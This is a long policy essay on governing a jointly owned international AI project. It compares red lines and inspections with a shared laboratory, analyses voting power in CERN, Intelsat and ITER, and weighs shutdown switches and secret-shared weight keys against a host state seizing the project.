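Critics who call a CERN for AI a distraction think governments should first adopt red lines, binding bans on the most dangerous AI capabilities and uses, and then create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that stopping dangerous work is urgent because a catastrophe could happen within months or years, and that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. If they are right on both points, a new laboratory would use up officials' time and money without stopping anyone from doing dangerous work.

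Red lines already have supporters. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations presented at the United Nations in September 2025, has more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider the risks intolerable, but each company chooses its own threshold.

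Agreeing on where to set a threshold is harder than agreeing that there should be one. For example, foreign inspectors could not check whether a company had crossed the American threshold for dangerous cyber capability, because that threshold is secret.

The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, although the critics cite nuclear weapons as a case in which governments agreed on limits first and built the institution later. The treaty expanded the agency's role to include checking that countries without nuclear weapons were not building them. This history suggests that a modest institution can be useful before governments are ready to accept strict limits, but also that those limits may take a long time, which is a problem for people who think a catastrophe may be months away.

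Nuclear inspections have sometimes failed. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but did not discover its secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that AI and nuclear technology are very different. Some differences would make an inspector's job harder. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what their chips are computing.

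Supporters of a joint project can accept that enforcement is urgent and still dispute the second premise. If nobody learns how to make AI safe beyond a red line, governments will have to enforce the line indefinitely, while better chips and algorithms make it easier to cross. A jointly owned laboratory under strict supervision might be the best place to do the research needed before the line could safely move.

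Inspection and joint ownership would complement each other most if the project had a monopoly. Its members would need inspectors to check that nobody was secretly training a rival model. The inspectors' job would be simpler, as in the atomic plan of 1946, because they would not have to judge the purpose of each large training run outside the project. The project could also offer countries something in return for accepting inspections, just as the nuclear treaty promises its members help with civilian nuclear energy.

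If the project were only another competitor, like the proposed European laboratory, it would need inspectors less and might compete with them for funding. The laboratory could give future inspectors experience with frontier models, but Britain's AI Security Institute, without having built such a model itself, has recruited people who can test them.

As critics argue, the leading countries would give up less under inspection than by merging their developers, because each would keep its own companies. But red lines would still require the United States and China to restrain those companies, and neither supported the September 2026 call to explore a new international institution for AI.

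### Trading for access

A country that mainly fears losing access to AI might not need a joint project or inspectors. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, proposes that allies make deals with the United States. They could host data centres and supply machines and materials for making chips in return for access to American models. They would also focus on using AI well rather than building it. He hopes these ties would make American companies and the US government depend on allies too.

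In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers what allies should do if this fails. He wrote it after the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. He says Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and hardly thought about its allies. This makes the problem harder to resolve by negotiation, because the United States was not trying to get anything from them. He argues that if frontier models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies cannot rely on the United States, it is logical for them to build their own frontier model, whatever it costs.

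He sees little strategic value in a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States shares its best models, allies can buy them. If it withholds them, a follower cannot study them and falls further behind, because American developers use them to speed up their own research.

This leaves out the cases in between, where the United States shares its models late, charges a high price, or offers weaker versions. An ally with its own model six months behind the frontier could then use that instead, and so could bargain for better terms. Leicht says that followers slightly weaken American developers' leverage, and he would encourage such followers as ordinary economic policy. They may therefore be more useful in a trading strategy than he suggests.

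He roughly estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier might cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on some 3 million advanced chips and their data centres. He also sets aside $80 billion for measures such as electricity subsidies, to keep voters from turning against the project. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. Washington could also tempt members away one at a time, so each would have to commit money that it could not later withdraw.

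The project would still need American chips. To secure their supply, its members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and raw materials from the United States. The threat might also persuade Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, to lobby on the project's behalf. Leicht thinks this could work but calls it highly risky, since allies would be using up leverage they could otherwise use to secure access. He doubts that governments will take that risk and considers trading for access the better-hedged option.

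This conclusion conflicts with his own claim that no economic incentive or mutual dependence truly binds the current American administration. If that is so, a deal for access would not bind it either. The United States could cut off a model in a day, while an embargo on chipmaking machines might take months or years to hurt the United States. An ally would gain faster leverage by hosting data centres that American customers relied on, provided it was willing to interfere with them.

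A deal for access also gives an ally no say in how developers build the models or when they stop. A government worried about its hospitals losing a useful service might accept that, but someone worried about a race to build uncontrollable AI would gain almost nothing from the deal.

### What the critics and supporters disagree about

Much of this dispute depends on how quickly AI would improve after AGI. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to catch up, and shareholders and trading partners would keep some leverage. Supporters of a joint project are more likely to expect a sudden leap, after which outsiders could do little and the people who controlled the first project would have far more influence than its customers or investors. Supporters also tend to think AI will be harder to control, so they are willing to accept a greater risk of concentrated power for the chance to pause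 development.

Supporters and critics also disagree about what would happen without a joint project. The argument that a joint project would reduce competition is strong if several companies would otherwise remain independent, but much weaker if the United States would nationalise or merge them anyway. Critics who want inspections instead of a joint laboratory assume that inspectors could detect forbidden work, and that safety research can wait or happen elsewhere.

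Nearly all the plans that include the United States depend on it keeping a promise. Bostrom expects it to respect property, Leicht hopes that mutual dependence will preserve access, and MacAskill relies on an agreement between governments. The United States broke such a promise to Britain in 1946, when it no longer needed British help with the atomic bomb, but kept one to the members of Intelsat, whom it still needed.

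## Do voting rules restrain the largest member?

A country with most of the votes in a joint project can outvote its partners without breaking a promise. MacAskill's plan for an American-led coalition accepts this in part, letting the United States "call the shots day to day", as Forethought puts it. The other members' influence over the remaining decisions would depend on the exact voting rules, where small changes in wording make a large difference.

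### The rules of four earlier organisations

CERN's voting rules come from its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971. Intelsat's first rules are in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the official British text of the 1964 treaty. Its second set is in the permanent INTELSAT agreement (1971), which took effect in 1973. Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts* reproduces the main voting clauses of the agreement that created ITER. Airbus Industrie rested on a contract between companies. French law let the partners choose their own voting rules, and otherwise gave each partner one vote and required unanimity.

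| Organisation | Who votes | Weight of each vote | What needs more than a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states | Equal | Two thirds for programmes, the budget and the Director-General; unanimity for new members and amendments |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Governments or their telecommunications bodies | Share of investment | Fourteen important matters: the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, falling to 8.5 for some after 60 days |
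| Intelsat, 1973 (Board of Governors) | About 20 Governors, some representing groups of members | Use of the system, up to 40% | All matters of substance: two thirds of the votes from at least four Governors, or all Governors but three |
| Airbus Industrie | Partner companies | Set by contract; equal by default | Set by contract; unanimity by default |
| ITER | Seven members, with the EU as one | Financial contribution | Unanimity for the budget, the Director-General, new members and amendments, among others |

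At CERN, richer members pay more, because contributions depend on national income, but each member has one vote. Among the original twelve members, a decision that needed a two-thirds majority took eight votes, so any five countries could block it. Outside observers had wanted weighted voting, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that drew partly on conversations with language models.

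ITER's members first try to reach consensus on matters that do not require unanimity. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Europe has 45.6% of the vote and each of the other six members has 9.1%, according to Forethought. The treaty (ITER Organization 2006) leaves the size of the required majority to the council's rules of procedure, which the members must adopt unanimously. The host must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

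### Measuring a member's power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Lockwood Payton cites research dating back to the 1950s on how the two differ. One standard measure in this research is the Banzhaf power index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965.

To calculate it, list every possible coalition of members and mark those with enough votes to pass a decision. Then count how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Each such case is a swing. A member's index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members:

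power of member *i* = swings of *i* ÷ swings of all members

The results add up to 1. A member with an index of 0 never changes the outcome, however many votes it has.

In 1979, for example, France and West Germany each held 37.9% of Airbus, Britain 20% and Spain 4.2%. If votes had been proportional to shares and a simple majority had been enough, any two of the three larger partners could have passed a decision, but no partner could have done so alone. The three would each have had a third of the voting power, despite Britain's smaller share, and Spain's vote could never have changed the outcome.

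ITER would be very different under the same rule, because Europe would need only one partner for a majority, while the other six members could outvote it only if they all agreed. Europe would have 62 of the 74 swings, or 84% of the power, with less than half the votes. Under unanimity, each of the seven members has one seventh of the power. ITER's list of unanimous decisions therefore protects the smaller members more than Europe's lack of a majority does.

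The index treats every coalition as equally likely and does not account for friendships or threats. It is most useful for finding votes that can never change the outcome.

### Intelsat in 1964

The annex to the 1964 treaty gave the United States 61 of 100 points. Fifteen European signatories shared 30.5, ranging from 8.4 for Britain to 0.05 for Vatican City. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2) had the remaining 8.5.

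Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, which is probably a misprint for the annex's 61.0%. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. That would have reduced 61.0% to 50.6%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%, less than a majority.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had on its own. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 73.5 points, which was the largest member's votes plus 12.5. These included the choice of satellites, budgets, prices, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and COMSAT's fee as manager. For some of them, the requirement fell to 69.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

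If Western Europe voted as one bloc, and Canada, Australia and Japan as another, the index comes out as follows:

| Type of decision | Points needed | United States | Western Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Over 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important | 73.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

With a threshold of 73.5 points, a coalition needs both the United States and Europe to win. Each has two swings, one with the third bloc present and one without it. The third bloc, Canada, Australia and Japan, has none, because it reaches only 69.5 points with the United States alone. If the threshold falls to 69.5 points, the United States can win with either partner, so it has three swings and the other two blocs have one each. The Shapley-Shubik index, which counts the orders in which members might join a coalition,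 then gives the United States two thirds of the voting power and the other blocs one sixth each.

Under the lower requirement, the United States still needed a partner, but Europe lost its veto. This rule applied only to the choice of satellites, budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system. Europe could still block a change in prices indefinitely, but it couldn't hold up the first satellites for more than two months. A meeting also required the largest member plus others with at least 8.5 points, so the Americans could not meet alone but could meet without any Europeans.

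Treating Europe as one bloc is a simplification, because Britain had insisted that European countries be free to vote separately, according to Forethought. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, the United States needed only four more points for an important decision, and Italy and Switzerland together had 4.2. New members weakened Europe further, because once they held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points the United States needed without any European help.

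Most decisions were unanimous, so the committee seldom used these rules, but they may still have affected the result. A European delegate who knew that the Americans could win in 60 days had a reason to settle on the first day. The minutes would then record a unanimous decision whether or not the allies got what they wanted.

### The cap of 1973

The permanent agreement limited any Governor to 40% of the votes. If a member's use of the satellites entitled it to more, the other Governors divided the excess equally, so small members gained the most relative to their size. With 20 other Governors, a member entitled to 52% would have lost 12 percentage points, and each of the others would have gained 0.6 points.

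The United States could no longer pass a substantive decision alone. It needed the support of at least three other Governors, and if it held the maximum 40% of the vote, they had to add another 26.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. It also lost the power to veto a decision alone. With 40%, it could stop the others from reaching two thirds, but a decision could also pass if all but three Governors supported it, regardless of their combined share of the vote. To block a decision, the United States therefore needed three other Governors to vote against it.

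Members also had equal votes in the Assembly of Parties, which considered amendments and general policy and needed a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters. But the Assembly could mostly only make recommendations on policy. The Board of Governors, where votes were weighted, approved budgets and contracts.

The 1973 rules are the clearest evidence in this comparison that a treaty can restrain a dominant founder, although that founder already expected its share to fall.

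### The arithmetic of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan resembles the 1964 rules more than the 1973 ones. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries that follow the project's rules and offers the remaining 23% for sale. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority and major ones two thirds.

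The United States could therefore decide every ordinary matter alone. It could also block every major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48%. If all shares carried votes, the nine founders would have 67%, a third of a point more than a major decision requires. Having to find 14.7 points among its allies and other countries to pass one would be a real restraint on the United States.

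But some shares would not carry votes. Companies could buy equity without getting a say in decisions, and the project would sell the 23% in stages. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and does not list it among the benefits for non-members in good standing. Their 10% may therefore carry no votes either. If two thirds means two thirds of the shares that can vote, the American position changes a great deal:

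| Situation | Points that can vote | American share of the votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares vote | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| None of the 23 points sold yet | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy 22 of the 23 points | 78 | 66.7% | Yes |
| All sold to countries, but the 10 points in good standing don't vote | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| The same, except that companies buy 12 of the 23 points | 78 | 66.7% | Yes |

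On this reading, the United States could pass major decisions alone from the first day, because none of the shares for sale would have been sold yet. It would lose that power only after other countries bought more than one point, or more than 11 points if countries in good standing had no vote. The project might choose its contractor and write the AI's first instructions before then.

The drafters could preserve the restraint on the United States by requiring two thirds of all the equity, whether or not it carried a vote, but this could give nearly every founder a veto. If companies bought the whole 23% and countries in good standing did not vote, the founders' 67% would be the only votes available, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. Fixing the American vote at 52%, as the plan's summary seems to intend, and dividing the other 48% among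 the countries entitled to vote would avoid both problems.

### The consent of six founders

Another safeguard, according to Forethought's summary of the plan, is that a major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. This check does not depend on who buys shares. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight in a plan that MacAskill calls unfinished. If governments signed the draft as it stands, the allies would lack their main protection.

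Suppose the United States had two thirds of the votes. Without the consent rule, its power index on major decisions would be 100% and everyone else's would be 0%. With the rule, it would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. Those eight can divide into supporters and opponents in 256 ways, and at least five support the decision in 93 of them, so the United States has 93 swings. Each ally has 35, one for each way that exactly four of the other seven can join the United States. The index is about 25% for the United States and 9.4% for each ally.

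These figures understate American power in one respect, because no proposal could pass without the United States, while the United States could pass one even if any three of its allies withheld their votes. The figures are also based on the assumption that the allies decide independently, but a government that relies on American troops may not feel free to vote against Washington.

Even so, six is a well-chosen threshold for this list of founders. Even if all five founders from the Five Eyes alliance agreed, they would need one of the four founders chosen for their role in making chips, so those four could block major decisions if they voted together.

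### Equal votes, caps or consent

Voting rules that protect a minority usually make decisions harder to reach. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main systems and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, but accept that it may be too new to use.

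Equal votes would restrain the United States the most. Under CERN's rules, five of the nine founders could outvote the other four on an ordinary matter, even if those four had paid for most of the project. The United States would have little reason to accept this. It kept developing countries out of the Intelsat talks partly to avoid equal votes, and Forethought says the United States is absent from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because votes there aren't weighted. CERN's members could accept equal votes more easily because an unwelcome decision might lose them money or a favourite experiment but wouldn't threaten their security.

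A cap would be a compromise. If Intelsat's 40% limit applied to MacAskill's plan and the eight other founders received the 12 percentage points above it, they would have 27% of the votes between them. If they divided those votes equally, the United States would need three allies for an ordinary decision. It would lose the day-to-day control that MacAskill expects to make the plan acceptable in Washington. A cap could take effect later, for example on a fixed date or once the project had built AGI, but the United States would have to agree to it at the start. Amendments are major decisions, so the United States could block a cap proposed later.

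The International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to reduce the largest member's votes once they are set. Changing the distribution of votes requires 85% of the total vote, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block a change alone. According to Forethought, this requirement has delayed reform even though the United States now has too many votes and China and Europe have too few.

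Requiring the consent of several founders seems the best fit for an American-led project, because it leaves routine work to the United States and requires broad agreement only for a short list of decisions. The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote on EU laws, uses a similar double test. Most laws need the support of at least 55% of member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries, so the three largest cannot do it by themselves.

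Consent rules can still cause deadlock. The UN Security Council needs the votes of nine of its fifteen members and the agreement of all five permanent ones, and it often fails to act. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which delegates whose organisations required consensus rated them as worse at solving problems. The survey measured opinions, and organisations may choose consensus because their problems are harder. But a deadlocked AI project could lose its lead, and it would then lose the ability to pause, which was the justification for creating it.

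Intelsat broke deadlocks by lowering the number of votes required after 60 days. That worked for satellites because the committee had to choose a design eventually, and a long delay would have harmed every member. The same rule would be dangerous for releasing a powerful AI model, because a dominant member could ignore its partners' objections for 60 days, then proceed with whichever ally was easiest to persuade. When members disagree about safety, a better fallback would be a smaller step, such as a trial with a few users that ended automatically unless the members renewed it.

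### Which decisions should need wide consent?

The draft treaty treats the following as major decisions:

- which company develops the AI;
- limits on the instructions that govern the AI's behaviour;
- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
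- amendments to the treaty and enforcement of its rules.

Members would also need two thirds of the votes to agree on a policy for scaling up the models safely.

The case for requiring wide consent is strongest for releasing the weights, because nobody can reverse a release. If the members can't agree, the weights stay secret and the members can vote again next year. Requiring unanimity among the founders might be reasonable. But one government could then keep a harmless and useful model from everyone else, so the members might set a lower requirement for old models that outsiders have already matched.

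Deployment is harder because decisions are frequent and delay can be harmful, as when a hospital has to wait for a safer version of a model while nine governments argue over the update. Instead of voting on every update, the founders could agree on safety tests and permitted uses, let the managers approve models that pass, and allow any four founders to call for a full vote. The treaty should also define deployment to include use inside the project, because a model that never reaches a customer could still automate AI research, which is where MacAskill expects the greatest danger.

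Stopping a model needs a different voting rule from deploying one. A two-thirds requirement protects the allies before deployment, but if it also applies to withdrawing a dangerous model, the United States can keep that model running against the wishes of every other member. Four founders, the number needed to refuse consent to deployment, could have the right to suspend a model for a limited time while the members investigate. They might abuse this right to bargain over something else, so the suspension should expire unless more members support it.

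The model's instructions matter most for preventing one country from taking control. The draft treaty would allow the members to forbid an AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The United States would gain the most from removing such a rule, so its own votes should not be enough to remove it. But a new project has no earlier instructions to fall back on, and developers can't train a useful model without any. The founders would do best to agree on a short set of core instructions before signing the treaty and make them very hard to change. The managers could then decide ordinary matters, such as the model's tone or its answers to medical questions.

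CERN admits a new country only if every member agrees, whereas MacAskill's draft invites all countries and treats excluding one that is willing to pay and follow the rules as a major decision. If the members failed to agree about China, China would presumably get in. That would encourage a rival to join, but the United States might find it unacceptable, because it could not keep China out alone if all shares were voted. Requiring every member's consent for admission would fix that, but one nervous ally could then keep out a country whose cooperation the project needed. Requiring the consent of six founders would again be sensible.

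The most serious gap is that the list of major decisions omits two about training outside the project, which are approving a member's own large training run and changing the size above which members need approval. Read literally, the draft would let the United States use its ordinary majority to license its own companies and refuse everyone else's, subject to checks that the models couldn't automate much AI research. A decision that could end the project's monopoly should need at least as much support as releasing one of its models.

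No list of major questions will cover everything, so someone must decide whether an unlisted question is major. On Intelsat's board after 1973, the chairman decided whether a question was substantive, and two thirds of the Governors present, each with one vote, could overrule him. MacAskill's draft has no such procedure. If the members made this decision by ordinary weighted vote, the United States could classify any unlisted question as ordinary and then decide it alone.

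## Do votes bind whoever holds the machines?

A vote to stop a model has no effect until somebody switches off the machines. A government with a share in a joint project has a legal claim, and a court might respond by awarding compensation or ordering a stop. Under the 1964 agreements in the UK Foreign Office text, Intelsat's members owned the satellites "in undivided shares". Britain owned 8.4% of every satellite and could not take one away. In MacAskill's draft treaty for an American-led AI project, the organisation itself would own the models, so no founder would be entitled to a copy.

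To stop a model, members need a physical means of control beyond their shares, such as a switch, a key they can withhold or a supply they can cut off. Without one, they would depend on the host state, the contractor and the project's own managers to obey their votes.

### The host state

A host government has police and courts. It can order staff to keep working, refuse visas to foreign colleagues, cut off the electricity, or classify the research so that only its own citizens may see it. It may also decide it wants a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If the United States joined an international project and later decided it wanted a national one, much of what it needed would already be on American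 soil.

Treaties usually protect international organisations from their hosts. The permanent INTELSAT agreement of 1971 kept the headquarters in Washington and required the United States to give staff immunity from legal proceedings over their official work. This immunity can protect staff in local courts, but the government that grants it can also ignore it.

Under the agreement, the Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, could punish a serious breach by ruling that the member responsible had left the organisation. This gave a country that needed satellite circuits reason to comply, but a country hosting an AI project would still have the data centres after being expelled.

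Each launch needed approval from Intelsat's committee, but the committee depended on its host country's rockets. The 1964 agreements even exempted rocket technology from the rule that contractors must share their inventions with all members.

### COMSAT as shareholder and manager

COMSAT managed the satellite system on behalf of Intelsat's committee. It also cast the American votes on that committee, which were the largest share, so it had the most say in supervising its own work.

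The 1964 agreements limited this power quite strictly on paper. COMSAT needed the committee's approval for any equipment contract above $500,000, a small sum in a programme estimated to cost $200 million. Approving a large contract or COMSAT's fee took more votes than COMSAT had. Any representative on the committee could demand the information he needed to do his job, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs.

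COMSAT's influence came from the work it did between votes. It drafted the budgets, recommended which type of satellite to build, evaluated the bids, chose the contractors and operated the satellites. The other members could reject a proposal, but to write a better one they needed engineers who knew the system as well as COMSAT's did. Martin Votaw, who joined COMSAT in August 1963, was responsible for the engineering and contracts of its satellites for about nine years. He spent the last four in the factories of the American companies TRW and Hughes with a team of about thirty, as he recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Martin Votaw* (1984).

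COMSAT made some important choices before it had any partners. It had already ordered the first satellite when the allies signed, according to Forethought. The agreements bound the new members to COMSAT's existing contracts and charged them their share of what it had already spent. An AI project that hired OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably likewise begin with the company's existing models, data and software.

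Intelsat also followed American preferences on technology, adopting the geostationary satellites that the US military wanted. For the third generation of satellites, COMSAT's managers chose one American company, TRW, over another, Hughes, which had built the first two and fought hard to keep the work, according to the COMSAT History Project's *David C Acheson*. Under the agreements, members were to receive contracts roughly in proportion to their investment, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This did little for Europe while American companies had a large technical lead.

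An AI company would be a more powerful contractor than COMSAT. George Sampson, a retiring military officer, recounts in the COMSAT History Project's *George Sampson* that members of COMSAT's board who wanted to hire him in late 1964 told him it had "no people, no satellites, no earth stations, nothing". They were exaggerating, but COMSAT did owe its position to Congress and the agreements. A leading AI company would enter negotiations with its own engineers, chips and frontier model, and could threaten to leave with them.

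### How the partners replaced COMSAT

The United States had meant COMSAT to run the system indefinitely, according to Shifflet's *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (1985). Most of the other members disagreed. In the COMSAT History Project's *Abbott Washburn*, Washburn said the central issue in the talks that began in 1969 was whether and how to put the organisation under international management.

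The 1971 agreement ended COMSAT's management in stages:

- From February 1973, COMSAT worked under a six-year contract. Intelsat's new Secretary General could watch it negotiate major contracts but could not take part in the negotiations or supervise the company.
- By the end of 1976, a Director General had to take charge of management, including the supervision of COMSAT.
- In February 1979 the contract ran out and Intelsat's own executive took over completely.

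COMSAT's management therefore ended ten years after the talks began, because the United States had agreed to end it. COMSAT could also hand over the work fairly cleanly. Organisations in the countries concerned, including Italy, already owned the ground stations that sent commands to the satellites, and Intelsat could hire new managers. An AI contractor, by contrast, could hand over a model's weights and secretly keep a copy. Even if it deleted every copy, its staff would remember how they had trained the model.

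MacAskill's plan partly avoids COMSAT's double role, because companies could own shares but not vote. The members could go further by setting an end date for the contract and placing engineers from several countries in the team that trains the model. Those engineers would need the right to report to their own governments, just as Votaw's team worked for COMSAT inside its contractors' factories.

### The project's own leaders

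The managers of a joint project could also disobey its members. They would have the passwords and would choose most of what the governing board saw. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the chief executive of a private AI company could outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it after building AGI. The head of an international project might be able to do the same, especially if AI had replaced many of the engineers who could otherwise refuse an improper order.

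One reader of their note asked how anyone would make sure that the AI's goal was the one the members had chosen. A vote can't ensure that, so the members would need their own experts to examine the training data, the training process and the finished model. Those experts should not depend on the managers for their jobs.

An emergency switch would help only if someone other than the managers controlled it. In Miotti's plan for a worldwide consortium, the consortium would maintain the switch. It could then stop a dangerous AI, but nobody outside could use the switch to stop the consortium. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an international organisation could cut off access to the models and compute it controlled, while states would have their own measures, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme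 cases. This is partly meant to prevent the organisation from becoming a tyranny, but it would also give states a legal excuse to attack a project they disliked.

### Data centres and switches

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once the project has built AGI. The plan Forethought published has three physical safeguards against this: data centres in several countries, shut-off switches, and encrypted weights that no founder could unlock alone. The draft treaty includes only the first.

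Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, where MacAskill expects electricity to be cheaper and easier to expand. The draft puts the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". One ally could therefore host all of that half. A literal reading would even allow it to be in the United States, which is also a founding member. The treaty should require the second half to be outside the United States and spread over several allies.

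If the United States seized its half, the allies would still have working data centres and perhaps a model to run on them. But the United States controls about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and could requisition chips from its own companies to replace what it had lost. Dividing the project's data centres would therefore do more to preserve the allies' access to AI than to stop the United States.

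The switches are meant to stop it. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to them, but MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, whether a switch would stop one data centre or all of them, or whether the machines could be restarted afterwards.

The chance of a shutdown depends heavily on whether one founder can act alone. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 5% chance of wanting to shut the project down in a given year, independently of the others. If any one of them could do it, the chance of a shutdown would be 37% a year. If four had to agree, it would be less than 0.1%. A switch that any founder could use alone would let New Zealand, or a hacker who broke into New Zealand's system, stop the whole project. Requiring four founders would make the switch much safer from misuse, but the allies would have to agree quickly during a crisis in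 which the United States was putting pressure on each of them.

If a shutdown switch works by sending a command to stop, a host can defeat it by cutting the cable. With Bostrom's proposed switch, the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending messages, so cutting the cable would stop the machines. Engineers inside the building could still try to remove the device that checks for the messages.

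MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. He offers a milder alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If the fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight allies would own about 22% of the founders' chips. Destroying those would penalize a breach but leave the United States with the other 78%.

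### How to split a key

The third safeguard relies on threshold secret sharing, a way of dividing a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together but any smaller group learns nothing about it. In a footnote, MacAskill suggests the best-known method, Shamir's Secret Sharing.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Choose a random slope, such as 3, and draw the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. Each government receives one point on the line:

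| Government | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 14 |

The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. Governments A and B can together work out that *y* rises by 3 for each step in *x*, so they subtract 3 from 8 and get 5. A and C, or B and C, can find it the same way. Government A can't find it alone, because it has only one point, and lines of every possible slope pass through that point, each giving a different secret. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

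Requiring more governments takes a more complicated curve. For six out of nine, the formula is

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

where *s* is the secret and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point. Any six points fix the curve and so reveal *s*, while five points are consistent with every possible value of *s*.

If the project split the weights themselves, every founder would receive a file as large as the whole model, because each share of a split secret is as long as the secret. Encrypting the weights with a short key and splitting the key would be more practical. Several countries could then safely store complete copies of the encrypted model.

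### Six founders out of nine

MacAskill would allow the founders to decrypt the weights only if two thirds of them, six of the nine, agreed to combine their shares of the decryption key. Any four could therefore block decryption by refusing. If four founders lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could recover the model from its encrypted copies.

Six allies could also unlock the model without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders. With an encrypted copy and their half of the data centres, those allies could run a model that the United States had voted to keep locked. This conflicts with the voting rules, which let the United States block any major decision.

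This would be a useful deterrent for the allies, because the United States could not deny them the model even if it seized its own data centres. American negotiators would probably object, but the designers could satisfy them by dividing the key into two parts, both of them necessary. The United States would hold one part, and any five of the eight allies could reconstruct the other, so any four allies could still block the unlocking of a model. But the United States could also withhold its part, leaving the allies unable to run the model in their own data centres.

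The founders would also have to decide how long an agreement to unlock lasts. Requiring nine governments to approve every day would be unworkable for a model in daily use, but if they unlock it once and leave it running, the lock no longer protects it.

### What the locks can't protect

Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because the chips need the weights in usable form to answer a question. A host could wait for the founders to unlock the model, then seize the building while the weights were in the machines' memory.

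Secure chips might make it harder for the host to defy a vote. A chip could decrypt the weights internally, block anyone from copying them out, and stop working unless it received fresh approval every week. The host would then have to break into the chips, but it would already possess them and could take its time. The other members would also have to trust the chip's designer, which would probably be an American company. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

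A dishonest engineer could also copy the weights during training, when the contractor works with them for months before there is a finished model to lock. Whoever creates and divides the key could keep a copy, which would make the shares useless. The members could watch one another create the key and require the training system to encrypt every saved version of the model, but both precautions depend on having trustworthy people present from the start.

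Finally, nobody can divide know-how into nine shares. If a host took over the buildings and persuaded the staff to stay, it could train a new model. A run that took three months on all the project's chips would take about six on half of them, if the work scaled evenly, and less time if the host added chips from private companies. Foreign staff might leave and some of the host's own citizens might refuse to help, which would slow the work further. Locked weights would therefore give the allies months to respond, but perhaps no longer.

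### What allies could still withhold

After a breach, the allies could use several of the threats that MacAskill lists for getting the United States to join the project, though some would take effect much faster than others.

| What allies withhold | When the host would feel it | What would end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | As soon as people left | AI that can do their work |
| Markets for AI products | As sales fell | Enough demand at home, or goals other than profit |
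| New chips | When the host needed more than it had | A large enough stock, or its own factories |
| Chipmaking equipment | Later, since existing factories would keep running | Its own equipment industry |

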